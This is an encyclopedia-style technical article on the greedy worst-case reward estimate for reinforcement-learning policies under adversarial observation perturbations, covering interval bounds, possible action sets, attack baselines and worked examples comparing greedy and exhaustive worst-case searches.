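# The greedy worst-case reward estimate for reinforcement-learning policies under state perturbation

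## Observation attacks and the worst-case reward of a policy

The greedy worst-case reward (GWC) estimates the lowest reward a trained reinforcement-learning policy can earn when an attacker slightly alters its observations. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), a paper on training policies to withstand such attacks, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. The true worst-case reward can be defined in one line, but it is practically impossible to compute for a policy built on a large neural network.

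### Policies, values and Q-networks

Reinforcement learning trains a program with rewards rather than worked examples. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in a state s and the program chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The program chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state.

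Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions of two functions that keep track of such totals. The value function V(s) is the discounted reward that a policy can expect from state s onward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and the policy makes every choice after that. Both satisfy a Bellman equation, which splits a long-run total into the next reward and the discounted value of wherever the next step leads:

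$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that approximates the Q-function of the best possible policy. The networks that Oikarinen and colleagues tested on Atari video games take in a grey-scale screen of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled between 0 and 1, and output one number per available action. The policy takes the action with the highest number. Training pushes Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′) on stored transitions, which are records (s, a, r, s′) of earlier play. In Pong, where a point won counts +1, a point lost counts −1 and the game ends at 21, a well-trained network wins 21 to 0. Its Q-values are nominal, meaning that they estimate future reward on the assumption that nobody interferes.

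### A change in what the policy observes

Suppose an attacker alters the screen before it reaches the network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modeled this formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and picks an altered state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted alterations. The policy then draws its action from π(·|ŝ). The next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state s, so changing a few pixels in Pong does not move the ball. This distinguishes state perturbations from other threats studied as robustness problems, such as a change in the environment's physics or an opponent who acts inside the environment.

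In most of this literature, B(s) is an ℓ∞ ball, the set of observations in which no coordinate differs from the true one by more than the perturbation radius ε. Other norms are possible. A common radius for Atari screens is 1/255, one step on a 256-level grey scale, but the attacker may change every pixel of every frame by up to that much. The ball is a convention and does not cover every known attack. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) excludes from its threat model semantic changes that leave the ball, including those that attackers produce with diffusion models. Attackers are usually assumed to know a lot. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker has the policy, every deployed defence and a clean copy of the environment.

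Tiny changes to observations can greatly reduce a policy's reward. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked ordinary DQNs with ε = 1/255 and averaged the scores over 20 runs per game. The score fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, in Pong, from 43,390 to 0 in RoadRunner, and from 1,325.5 to 29.5 in BankHeist.

A policy can be fragile even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues solved a small grid world exactly, using a table. The agent receives +1 for reaching a target and −1 for each time it enters a trap. An attacker who may only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one can steer this agent into a trap again and again, so its total reward falls without limit.

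### The optimal attacker of a fixed policy

Hold the policy fixed, and the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own. Its states are the true states of the environment, and its action at s is the choice of an altered observation ŝ in B(s). Policy and environment merge into a single machine that responds to this choice:

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

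Whenever the policy earns r, the attacker earns −r. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses this construction to prove that an optimal attacker exists under the same mild conditions that guarantee an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process. This attacker needs no randomness and no memory, since the current state is enough. The value of the policy under attack then has a Bellman equation as well, with a minimum over observations:

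$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Each application of the right-hand side multiplies the error by at most γ, so a computer can solve a small problem by iteration.

A policy's nominal reward alone is a very poor predictor of its reward under attack, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. The example has three states, two actions and γ = 0.99. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other gives a reward of 1 in the second and third. The best nominal policy collects a reward at every step and has a value of 100. Suppose an attacker can report any state as any other. It reports the first state as the second, and the second and third as the first, so the policy always picks the wrong action and its value falls to 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state has a value of 50 with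 or without the attack, because false reports don't change how it acts.

The difficulty of finding an optimal attack depends on the size of the problem. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that the reduction also covers attacks on actions, rewards and true states, and that an attacker can plan optimally in polynomial time. Defence, where the policy may change too, is NP-hard in general. Polynomial time helps when the states fit in a table. They do not fit when the states are screens, and an attacker usually has no explicit formula for the transition probabilities either. The attacker then has to try perturbations and learn from the rewards, which is reinforcement learning with the sign of the reward reversed.

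### The worst-case reward and two obstacles to computing it

Oikarinen and colleagues define the worst-case reward over a whole episode, without discounting, as game scores usually are:

$$R_{wc}=\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t)$$

Here δ_t is the perturbation the attacker adds at step t, and the minimum is over all permitted sequences of perturbations. If the environment is random, the minimum should be read as being over rules that choose δ_t after the attacker sees s_t, since an attacker who can react does at least as much harm as one who commits in advance.

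One obstacle arises within a single step. A perturbation affects what happens next only through the action the DQN takes, so the attacker needs to know which actions it can force at this state. It can force an action if some image in the ball gives that action the highest Q-value. The ball has 7,056 dimensions, one per pixel, and the network is a complicated function on it. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the exact search is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows explosively with problem size. A quick search may miss such an image even when one exists. Computing bounds on the network's outputs avoids the exact search but admits some actions that no attacker can force.

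The other obstacle is the length of the episode, even if we know which actions an attacker can force at every state. With two such actions at each of 100 decisions, there are 2^100 action sequences, or about 10^30. In a small problem, the Bellman equation avoids enumerating them because all sequences that reach the same state share one table entry. When the states are screen images, there are too many to store in a table.

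GWC avoids the enumeration by choosing the action that looks most harmful at each step, but it can miss the worst outcome. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attackers "myopic" because they keep the agent from its best action now, while a planning attacker may let the agent do well for some time while leading it into a trap.

### Attack results and certificates

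Since nobody can compute R_wc for a large network, the practical question is from which side a given number approaches it. An attack that somebody has actually carried out is one of the options in the minimum, so the expected reward under it cannot be lower than R_wc. A certificate is a proved bound that no permitted attack can break, so it cannot be higher:

$$\text{certificate}\ \le\ R_{wc}\ \le\ \text{expected reward under any actual attack}$$

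Measured attack results are averages over a limited number of episodes, so the right-hand inequality holds for them up to sampling noise.

The attack behind the Atari collapses above is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the true screen, computes how each pixel affects the network's preference for its current action, moves all pixels a little in the direction that weakens this preference, and clips the result back into the ball. It typically runs ten such rounds per frame. PGD needs the network's gradients but no knowledge of the game. This is also a weakness, because the common, untargeted form is designed to change the action regardless of the effect on the score, and sometimes the new action is better. One robustly trained network from Oikarinen and colleagues averaged 33.2 on Freeway without attack and 33.4 under PGD with ε = 3/255. The difference is about the size of the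 error margins, but an attack that leaves the score unchanged is no evidence that a stronger attack would also leave it unchanged.

Learned attackers are trained to reduce the policy's reward directly. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network on the attacker's decision process. At each step, the network proposes a perturbation, the algorithm clips it to the ball, the policy acts, and the attacker receives −r. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the trained attacker because it only approximates the optimal one. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an ordinary policy received a reward of 7,117 without attack and 489 under the strongest earlier attack. The learned attacker lowered the reward to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

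This method is harder to use on images, because the attacker's action is then a whole image. For policies like a DQN, Sun and colleagues split the work in two. A learned "director" plans over the episode and decides which action the victim should take, and a gradient search, the "actor", looks for a perturbation that forces that action. With ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level, their attacker, PA-AD, lowered a Pong DQN's score to −21. The best step-by-step attack lowered it to −14, and the attacker that had to learn to produce whole images left it at 20.

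An attack result can be far above R_wc. One robustly trained policy for the simulated four-legged robot Ant, with ε = 0.15, earned 4,292 without attack, 3,412 under the strongest attack of 2020, 2,511 under the learned attacker of 2021, and −1,296 under PA-AD. Each score is a valid upper bound on R_wc, but the 2020 and 2021 results were badly wrong as estimates of the worst case. Evaluators have responded by running more attackers. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, run 2,328 separately configured attackers against each training method in each environment, where earlier work used between 30 and 216. This makes a large gap between the lowest score found and R_wc less likely, but it does not guarantee that the policy cannot score lower.

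A certified lower bound on reward is hard to make informative. For example, −21 is a valid certificate for every Pong policy because it is the lowest possible score. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues obtained a useful certificate for a robustly trained Pong network. They used output bounds to prove that no perturbation within 1/255 could change the action at any frame of the test runs, so an attacked run would be identical to the nominal run and still score 21. On RoadRunner, the same kind of proof covered only 47.5% of the actions. At a frame without proof, the attacker may be able to change the action and lead the game to states where no bounds have been checked. They conclude that a "certified reward" is out of reach for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are complex.

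Computing GWC requires playing out episodes, as measuring an attack does, although GWC is neither an actual attack nor, in general, a certificate. An offline bound needs no new steps in the environment because it uses only the networks and stored transitions, which can have come from ordinary play without an attack. Andam and colleagues describe WocaR-RL, a training method from 2022, as learning a worst-case Q-function without collecting any trajectories under attack.

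## Bounding the actions an attacker can force

A search for harmful perturbations can miss an action that an attacker could force. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from image classification, in which a small network classifies a handwritten digit as an eight. A PGD attack with 200 rounds and 10 random restarts found no perturbation within ε = 0.1 that changed the classification, but an exhaustive search found one that changed it to a two. GWC instead computes a range guaranteed to contain each Q-value and keeps every action that these ranges do not rule out.

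### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues turned into a practical training method, needs the least computation to find such ranges. It starts by giving each pixel x the interval from x − ε to x + ε. It then works through the network layer by layer and gives every unit an interval that contains all the values it can take.

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Convolutions, which apply one small set of weights all over an image, are also linear. If μ is the list of the intervals' centres and r the list of their radii, the layer's output intervals have

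$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre changes as an ordinary input would. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, every input moves in the direction that pushes the output the same way. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1, no constant, and inputs 0.5 ± 0.1 and 0.3 ± 0.1. Its centre is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and its radius is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its interval is [0.4, 1.0]. In the DQNs of Oikarinen and colleagues, each first-layer unit reads a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so its radius is ε times the sum of 64 absolute weights.

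The ReLU that follows replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others alone. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. [0.4, 1.0] stays the same, and [−0.2, 0.4] becomes [0, 0.4]. After the last layer, each action i has a lower bound Q̲ᵢ and an upper bound Q̄ᵢ on its Q-value. Computing these bounds takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

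The intervals are always valid, but they are often much too wide. IBP treats the units of a layer as if they could vary independently, although they all depend on the same pixels. Even if two units never reach their highest values on the same screen, the next layer's interval allows for it. The excess width grows with depth. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes simple intervals as too loose for deep networks.

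Oikarinen and colleagues simplify the calculation for their DQNs, which compute Q(s, a) as the sum of a state value V(s) and an advantage A(s, a) for each action. They bound only the advantages and keep V(s) at its unperturbed value. A perturbation can also change V(s), but that change shifts all the Q-values by the same amount and does not affect which is highest. The results are therefore valid for comparing actions, though they are not strict bounds on the perturbed Q-values.

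Some policies instead use a network that computes a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. To get an upper bound on an action's probability, Oikarinen and colleagues combine the upper bound on its score with the lower bounds on all the other scores.

### The possible action set

The possible action set contains every action whose upper bound reaches the largest of the lower bounds:

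$$\Gamma(s)=\{\,i:\ \overline Q_i\ \ge\ \max_j \underline Q_j\,\}$$

Suppose three actions have the Q-value intervals [2.0, 2.6], [1.7, 2.1] and [1.2, 1.8]. The largest lower bound is 2.0, so Γ contains the first two actions. It excludes the third because, whatever the attacker does, that action's Q-value is at most 1.8 and the first action's is at least 2.0.

This rule cannot leave out an action that an attacker can force. If a perturbation δ makes the policy take action i, then action i has the highest Q-value at s + δ, and for every action j

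$$\overline Q_i\ \ge\ Q_i(s+\delta)\ \ge\ Q_j(s+\delta)\ \ge\ \underline Q_j$$

The outer inequalities hold because the bounds are valid, and the middle one holds because the policy selects action i. The upper bound of i is therefore at least as large as every lower bound, including the largest, so i is in Γ. The proof holds however loose the bounds are, and loosening them can only add actions to Γ.

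Even perfectly tight intervals can add actions that no attacker can force. Suppose a hidden unit h can take any value in [0.4, 0.6], and the last layer computes Q₁ = h and Q₂ = h − 0.1. The intervals are [0.4, 0.6] for action 1 and [0.3, 0.5] for action 2. They overlap, so action 2 enters Γ. But no attacker can force action 2, because Q₁ is larger by 0.1 at every value of h. Q₂ could exceed Q₁ only if h were higher in the formula for Q₂ than in the formula for Q₁, and h has the same value in both.

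Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) plot such cases in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with one action's Q-value on each axis. In this example, the pairs (Q₁, Q₂) that an attacker can reach form a line segment from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.5). The whole segment lies below the diagonal, where action 1 has the higher Q-value. The two intervals form a box around the segment, and one corner of the box, (0.4, 0.5), lies above the diagonal.

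Bounding the difference Q₁ − Q₂ directly removes the error. The difference is h − (h − 0.1) = 0.1, with no uncertainty left, whereas subtracting the separate intervals gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. This works for any network whose last layer is linear. If wᵢₖ is the weight of hidden unit k in the formula for Qᵢ, and rₖ is the radius of that unit, the two ways of bounding the difference have the radii

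$$\sum_k |w_{1k}-w_{2k}|\,r_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k \big(|w_{1k}|+|w_{2k}|\big)\,r_k$$

The first, for the direct bound, is never larger than the second. In the example, the first is 0 and the second is 0.2. Gowal and colleagues use the direct bound on image classifiers and report a small but consistent improvement. Applied to Γ, the direct bound would drop action i whenever some Qⱼ − Qᵢ has a lower bound above 0. The published algorithm for GWC compares separate intervals, so it would keep action 2.

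Comparing actions in pairs can still include an action that the attacker cannot force. For example, suppose h ranges over [0, 1], with Q₁ = h, Q₂ = 1 − h and Q₃ = 0.4. Either Q₁ or Q₂ is always at least 0.5, so action 3 never has the highest value. But Q₃ exceeds Q₁ when h < 0.4 and exceeds Q₂ when h > 0.6, so neither pairwise comparison rules out action 3.

### Tighter bounds and their cost

Linear relaxation methods reduce the looseness that builds up inside the network by tracking how each unit depends on the pixels. They bound each unit's value below and above with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. CROWN (2018) is a leading method of this kind. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends it to general network architectures in the software library auto_LiRPA.

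Linear layers pose no difficulty, because a linear function of linear functions is linear. The treatment of a ReLU depends on the interval [l, u] of its input z. If l is above 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is below 0, its output is 0. For the remaining units, which Everett and colleagues call "undecided", the method encloses the ReLU curve between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, and CROWN sets this slope to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise. With l = −1.5 and u = 1.5, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.75, which gives the exact output, 0, at z = −1.5. IBP's upper bound is the constant 1.5. Xu and colleagues note that with a lower slope of 0, this relaxation is provably tighter than IBP's.

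At the end, each output has linear bounds in the pixels. If the lower bound is w·x + c, its smallest value in the ball around the true screen x₀ is w·x₀ + c − ε Σ|wₖ|. The same calculation works for a difference of Q-values, which can exclude actions from Γ that separate bounds leave in. In the example with h, each separate interval is already exact, so CROWN could not exclude action 2 without bounding the difference.

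The extra precision takes more time and memory. The method needs an interval for every hidden unit before it can draw its lines, and computing all of these with linear bounds takes a lot of computation. A common compromise uses IBP for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the outputs. The computation it requires is proportional to the number of outputs, which for a Q-network is the number of actions. Xu and colleagues measured it on a convolutional network that sorts images into ten classes. One pass through the training data took 12 seconds in ordinary training, 22 with IBP and 56 with the compromise, and memory use was 4.4, 7.1 and 20.5 gigabytes respectively. Evaluating a finished policy is less demanding than training one, so the extra time and memory are a weaker reason to use plain intervals for GWC than for training.

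How much tighter the bounds become depends on the network. Xu and colleagues took a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, trained without any robustness method, and let an attacker replace one word with a synonym. Without an attack, the Transformer classified 82.0% of the test sentences correctly. With IBP, they could prove that it would still classify 0.6% correctly under attack, and with linear bounds they could prove this for 65.0%. For an LSTM, an older type of network, neither method could prove it for more than 0.6%.

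### Networks trained with a bound

The large gap on the Transformer nearly disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained with the bounds. With replacements of up to six words allowed, the proved accuracy was 76.6% with IBP and 77.4% with the compromise. This kind of training computes its loss from the bounds, so the loss can fall either because the network's outputs become steadier or because its weights change in a way that brings the computed bounds closer to the true range. Gowal and colleagues saw the second effect in a toy network, where the intervals were very loose at first and tightened during training. For their IBP-trained digit classifiers at ε = 0.3, IBP showed that the worst-case error rate was no more than 8.21%, and a solver that needed far more computation lowered this bound only to 8.05%.

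A network trained to fit one bound may still be hard to verify with others, so Gowal and colleagues compared training methods with the expensive solver instead of IBP. The same problem arises with policies. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained DQNs with two versions of one robustness objective, one using PGD to search for harmful perturbations and the other using IBP. In Pong, the PGD version won 21 to 0 under both attacks tested, yet the bounds certified none of its actions. Li and colleagues explain that PGD underestimates the worst-case loss during training, while IBP overestimates it. A large Γ can thus mean that a policy is fragile, or only that the bounds are loose on its network. Using IBP to compare an IBP-trained policy with another policy favours the IBP-trained one.

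Tighter bounds in training do not necessarily produce a better policy. Oikarinen and colleagues trained with IBP because it takes little compute, and repeated the training with tighter bounds from a combination of CROWN and IBP. The results were similar in Pong and BankHeist, but in RoadRunner the average score under PGD with ε = 1/255 was 44,445 with IBP and 34,160 with the tighter bounds.

### The action certification rate

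The same bounds give a simpler measure of robustness. Γ always contains the nominal action, since the attacker may leave the observation alone. If it contains nothing else, no allowed perturbation can change what the policy does at that state. The action certification rate (ACR) is the share of visited states where this holds:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{\text{number of visited states } s_t \text{ with only one action in } \Gamma(s_t)}{\text{number of visited states}}$$

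The 47.5% that Zhang and colleagues reported for RoadRunner in 2020 is such a rate.

Papers differ in which states they count. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, collect them from runs without an attack. Li and colleagues define ACR over runs under attack. If the rate is 100%, the choice makes no difference for a deterministic policy, because an attack then leaves the run unchanged. Below 100%, states reached only under attack may be easier or harder to certify. The rate defined by Li and colleagues also depends on which attack the evaluator runs.

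Nie and colleagues avoid interval calculations by building a network in which no action's score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. Within radius ε, the best score can fall by at most ε and the runner-up can rise by at most ε, so a gap of 2ε certifies the action.

ACR is also a poor guide to reward because it counts every state equally. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that changing a single early action can put the policy on a completely different course. Suppose an episode has 1,000 decisions, each worth 1 point, and one wrong turn ends all further reward. If the bounds certify every decision except one, and the attacker can force the wrong turn there, the ACR is 99.9% wherever that decision falls. But the worst-case reward is 1 if it is the second decision and 999 if it is the last. Certifying the later states doesn't help when the wrong turn comes second, because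 the policy never reaches them.

A low ACR can be equally misleading. In Pong, the ball is sometimes so far away that the paddle has time to recover from any move. An attacker who can change the action at all of these moments may still not gain a point. Conversely, a network that outputs the same Q-values for every screen has an ACR of 100%, however badly it plays. To find out how much harm a changed action does, an evaluator has to follow the game after that action and add up the rewards.

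## Computing the greedy worst-case reward

GWC plays out an episode, taking at each step the action in Γ with the lowest nominal Q-value, and reports the total reward.

### The algorithm

Oikarinen and colleagues start with the running total at 0 and repeat four steps until the episode ends:

1. Run the network on the true observation to get the nominal Q-values, and compute lower and upper bounds on them for radius ε.
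2. Form Γ(s_t) from the bounds.
3. Take the action in Γ(s_t) with the lowest nominal Q-value.
4. Observe the reward and the next state, and add the reward to the total.

In symbols,

$$a_t=\arg\min_{i\in\Gamma(s_t)}Q_i(s_t),\qquad \text{GWC}=\sum_t r_t$$

In the earlier example with the intervals [2.0, 2.6], [1.7, 2.1] and [1.2, 1.8], Γ contains only the first two actions. If the nominal Q-values are 2.3, 1.9 and 1.5, the algorithm takes the second action. The third has a lower Q-value but is not in Γ. For a network that outputs action probabilities, the algorithm takes the least probable action in Γ.

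The bounds only determine which actions are available. The ranking uses the Q-values at the true state because a perturbation doesn't change what an action does in the environment.

The algorithm sends the chosen action straight to the environment without building a perturbed observation. It assumes that for each action in Γ, an attacker could find a perturbation that causes it. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well a particular attack searches the ball, but the run may include actions that no perturbation could have caused. With IBP, each decision takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network, whereas a ten-step PGD attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes.

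### Earlier attacks that aim for the lowest Q-value

The idea of steering a policy towards its lowest-valued action predates GWC. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines an attack as a perturbation that makes the policy more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value. Its simplest method draws several random perturbations, checks which action the policy takes under each, and keeps the perturbation whose action has the lowest Q-value at the true state. GWC also chooses the action with the lowest Q-value, but from Γ instead of from the actions that a few random perturbations trigger.

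In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) describe a greedy attacker who looks for an observation within ε of the true one that makes the policy take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. They tested a policy that steers a simulated vehicle past a pedestrian by choosing among 11 headings, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. They approximated this attacker with a single gradient step, which computes how each input affects the network's preference for the worst heading and moves every input by ε in the direction that strengthens it.

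The attacker described by Lütjens and colleagues always targets the lowest-valued action, and its definition provides no alternative if no observation in the ball triggers that action. GWC takes the lowest-valued action that the bounds allow. The attacker also has to produce an observation, and its single gradient step can fail to change the action or can trigger one other than the target. But because this is an actual attack, its expected reward cannot be lower than R_wc, whereas GWC can be.

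### Exhaustive search over the same sets

To check the greedy choice, Oikarinen and colleagues also define the absolute worst-case reward (AWC), which tries every action in Γ at every state. The algorithm keeps a list of states, each paired with the total reward collected on the way there. It removes a pair from the list, computes Γ for its state, and takes each action in Γ. If an action ends the episode, the algorithm compares the total reward with the lowest found so far and keeps the lower. Otherwise, it adds the new state and its total to the list. When the list is empty, the lowest total is the AWC.

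If the algorithm always removes the newest pair, it performs a depth-first search, which follows one line of play to its end before backing up to the most recent untried action. This saves memory. With two actions in Γ at each of 20 decisions, the list never holds more than 20 pairs, whereas a search that finished each level before starting the next would hold about half a million.

Running time is the bigger problem. In this example, GWC takes 20 steps in the environment and AWC takes 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150. In general, the number of steps grows linearly with episode length for GWC and exponentially for AWC. States where Γ contains one action add no branches, so the search is much easier for a policy with a high ACR. For example, if every possible episode has 1,000 decisions, and Γ contains two actions at ten of them and one action at the rest, there are only 1,024 possible action sequences.

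The published AWC algorithm also searches a state again each time a new path reaches it. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar depth-first search but stores results to avoid repeated work. It also abandons a line of play once its total reward reaches the lowest total already found. This is safe if no later reward can be negative. In Pong, where a lost point counts −1, a line with a high total could still end up with the lowest.

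The search by Wu and colleagues applies to a smoothed policy, which averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. Averaging limits how fast the Q-values can change, so they can compute, for each alternative action, a radius below which no perturbation can make the policy choose it. The search follows only the actions whose radii do not exceed ε. The lowest total reward it finds is a lower bound on the smoothed policy's reward in a deterministic environment, at a confidence level that depends on the number of noisy copies. The bound does not apply to the original, unsmoothed policy.

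### An example with three actions

GWC and AWC can differ, as in a small deterministic game that has no discounting and lasts at most two steps. In the starting state, Γ contains actions A, B and C, with nominal Q-values of 10, 6 and 8. A ends the game with 10 points and B ends it with 6. C earns nothing immediately and leads to a second state, where Γ contains action D, which earns 8, and action E, which earns 0. The policy normally takes D.

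Without an attack, the policy takes A and earns 10. The greedy algorithm takes B, which has the lowest Q-value, and outputs 6. AWC follows all four trajectories, which have total rewards of 10, 6, 8 and 0, and outputs the lowest, 0.

The greedy algorithm misses the zero because a nominal Q-value is calculated as if there were no attacks after the first action. C has a value of 8 only if the policy goes on to take D. If attacks continue, the three actions are worth 10, 6 and 0, and choosing the lowest value would lead to C. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) use values that account for continued attacks in their method, WocaR-RL. They say GWC differs from their own estimate in using a greedy strategy and in needing to interact with the environment. They illustrate the danger with two routes home that both avoid every rock when nobody attacks,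 though one passes so close to a bomb that a very small deviation reaches it. The nominal reward is similar on both routes, so it doesn't show which one is dangerous.

Pattanaik and colleagues argued that a trained agent's value function already contains information about the worst sequence of actions, so an attacker doesn't need to search for one. Sun and colleagues object that the "worst" action is ambiguous, since a Q-value depends on which policy acts afterwards. They use a small deterministic game to prove that always minimizing the Q-value can fail to produce the strongest attack. In this game, the first action leads to one of two states. The greedy attacker steers toward the state with the lower nominal value, but a further attack would do more damage in the other state. Sun and colleagues list Oikarinen and colleagues among those who use this greedy approach.

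The difference between GWC and AWC can be arbitrarily large. If E gave −1,000 points instead of 0, AWC would be −1,000 and GWC would still be 6. Looking two steps ahead would detect the loss in this game, but would miss it if the loss came one step later.

### Which way the estimate can err

How GWC compares with the true worst case depends on which actions in Γ an attacker can actually force. Γ is the same in every row of this table, so neither AWC nor GWC changes from row to row.

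| Actions in Γ that no attacker can force | AWC | GWC | R_wc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B and E | 0 | 6 | 8 |

If an attacker can force everything in Γ, it forces C and then E, so R_wc is 0 and GWC is too high. If E is a false inclusion, C leads to 8 points and the attacker does best by forcing B, so GWC equals R_wc. If B is also a false inclusion, the attacker can only choose between 10 points from A and 8 from C, so R_wc is 8. GWC is then too low because it includes B, which the attacker cannot force.

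Greedy choice can make GWC too high, and false inclusions in Γ can make it too low. These errors can partly cancel, and a reader can't tell from GWC alone which is larger.

AWC has a fixed order relative to both of the other quantities when the policy and the environment are deterministic:

$$\text{AWC}\le\text{GWC}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{AWC}\le R_{wc}$$

AWC cannot exceed GWC because the exhaustive search includes the greedy run. AWC also cannot exceed R_wc, because Γ contains every action an attacker can force, so the search includes every run an attack could produce. AWC is therefore a certified lower bound on R_wc, but only for the state where the search starts. GWC can be above or below R_wc, as the table shows.

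If Γ contained only actions that an attacker can force, AWC would equal R_wc, because the attacker gets a new perturbation at every step and could force any sequence of those actions. GWC would then be the reward under a feasible attack, so it could only overestimate R_wc.

Bounds that are tighter but still imperfect don't necessarily improve GWC. In the last row of the table, R_wc is 8 and GWC is 6. If a better method rules out B but not E, the greedy algorithm chooses between A and C, takes C because its Q-value of 8 is lower, and then takes E. GWC falls to 0, which is further from R_wc. Ruling out E as well would raise GWC to exactly 8.

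### How GWC can rise with the perturbation radius

An attacker with a larger radius can still do everything it could before, so R_wc cannot rise as ε grows, but GWC can. Suppose that at ε = 1/255, each Q-value in the starting state has bounds 1.5 above and below its nominal value. The largest lower bound is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. C has an upper bound of 9.5 and is in Γ, but B has an upper bound of 7.5 and is not, so the greedy algorithm takes C. If the bounds at the second state are loose enough to keep E in Γ, the algorithm then takes E and returns 0.

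If the radius doubles and the bounds widen to 3 on each side, the largest lower bound drops to 7, and B enters Γ with an upper bound of 9. The greedy algorithm then chooses B, the game ends, and GWC is 6. The policy appears more robust against this stronger attacker only because the extra option drew the greedy algorithm away from a line of play with a lower reward.

AWC cannot rise in this way if the evaluator uses IBP. A larger radius widens every interval, so Γ can gain actions but never lose them, and the minimum is over a larger set of runs. The lower bound from the search by Wu and colleagues never rises either, because the search raises ε step by step, adds the branches that become possible, and keeps the old ones.

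An evaluator who has computed GWC at several radii can partly correct it by reporting the lowest value found at any radius up to ε. This works in a deterministic environment with IBP bounds because the action sequence of any greedy run at a smaller radius is also permitted at a larger one. In the example, the corrected value is 0 at both radii. The corrected curve never rises as ε grows and never falls below AWC, but it can still miss the worst sequence of actions.

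### Errors in the Q-network

So far, the example has used exact Q-values, but a real network only approximates them. Pattanaik and colleagues state that their definition of the worst action assumes a policy trained well enough that its Q-values are close to optimal. Q-values stored in a table become close to optimal as training time goes to infinity, but there is no general proof of this for neural networks.

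GWC depends only on the order of the Q-values, so some errors are harmless. Oikarinen and colleagues found, for example, that SA-DQN, the robust DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020, consistently overestimated its Q-values in an episode of Freeway. If a network overestimates every action at a state by the same amount, the greedy choice doesn't change. An error that reorders the actions can change the choice and make the estimate better or worse. If the network in the example valued B at 8.5 instead of 6, the greedy algorithm would take C and find the zero by luck. If C ended the game with 8 points and the network valued B at 9, the algorithm would take C and report 8, although an attacker who could force B would limit the policy to 6.

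Such errors are probably more common in a greedy run than in ordinary play. Most training data comes from states that the policy reaches by playing reasonably well. A run that repeatedly takes the lowest-valued action soon leaves these states, and the network has been trained less on estimating values elsewhere.

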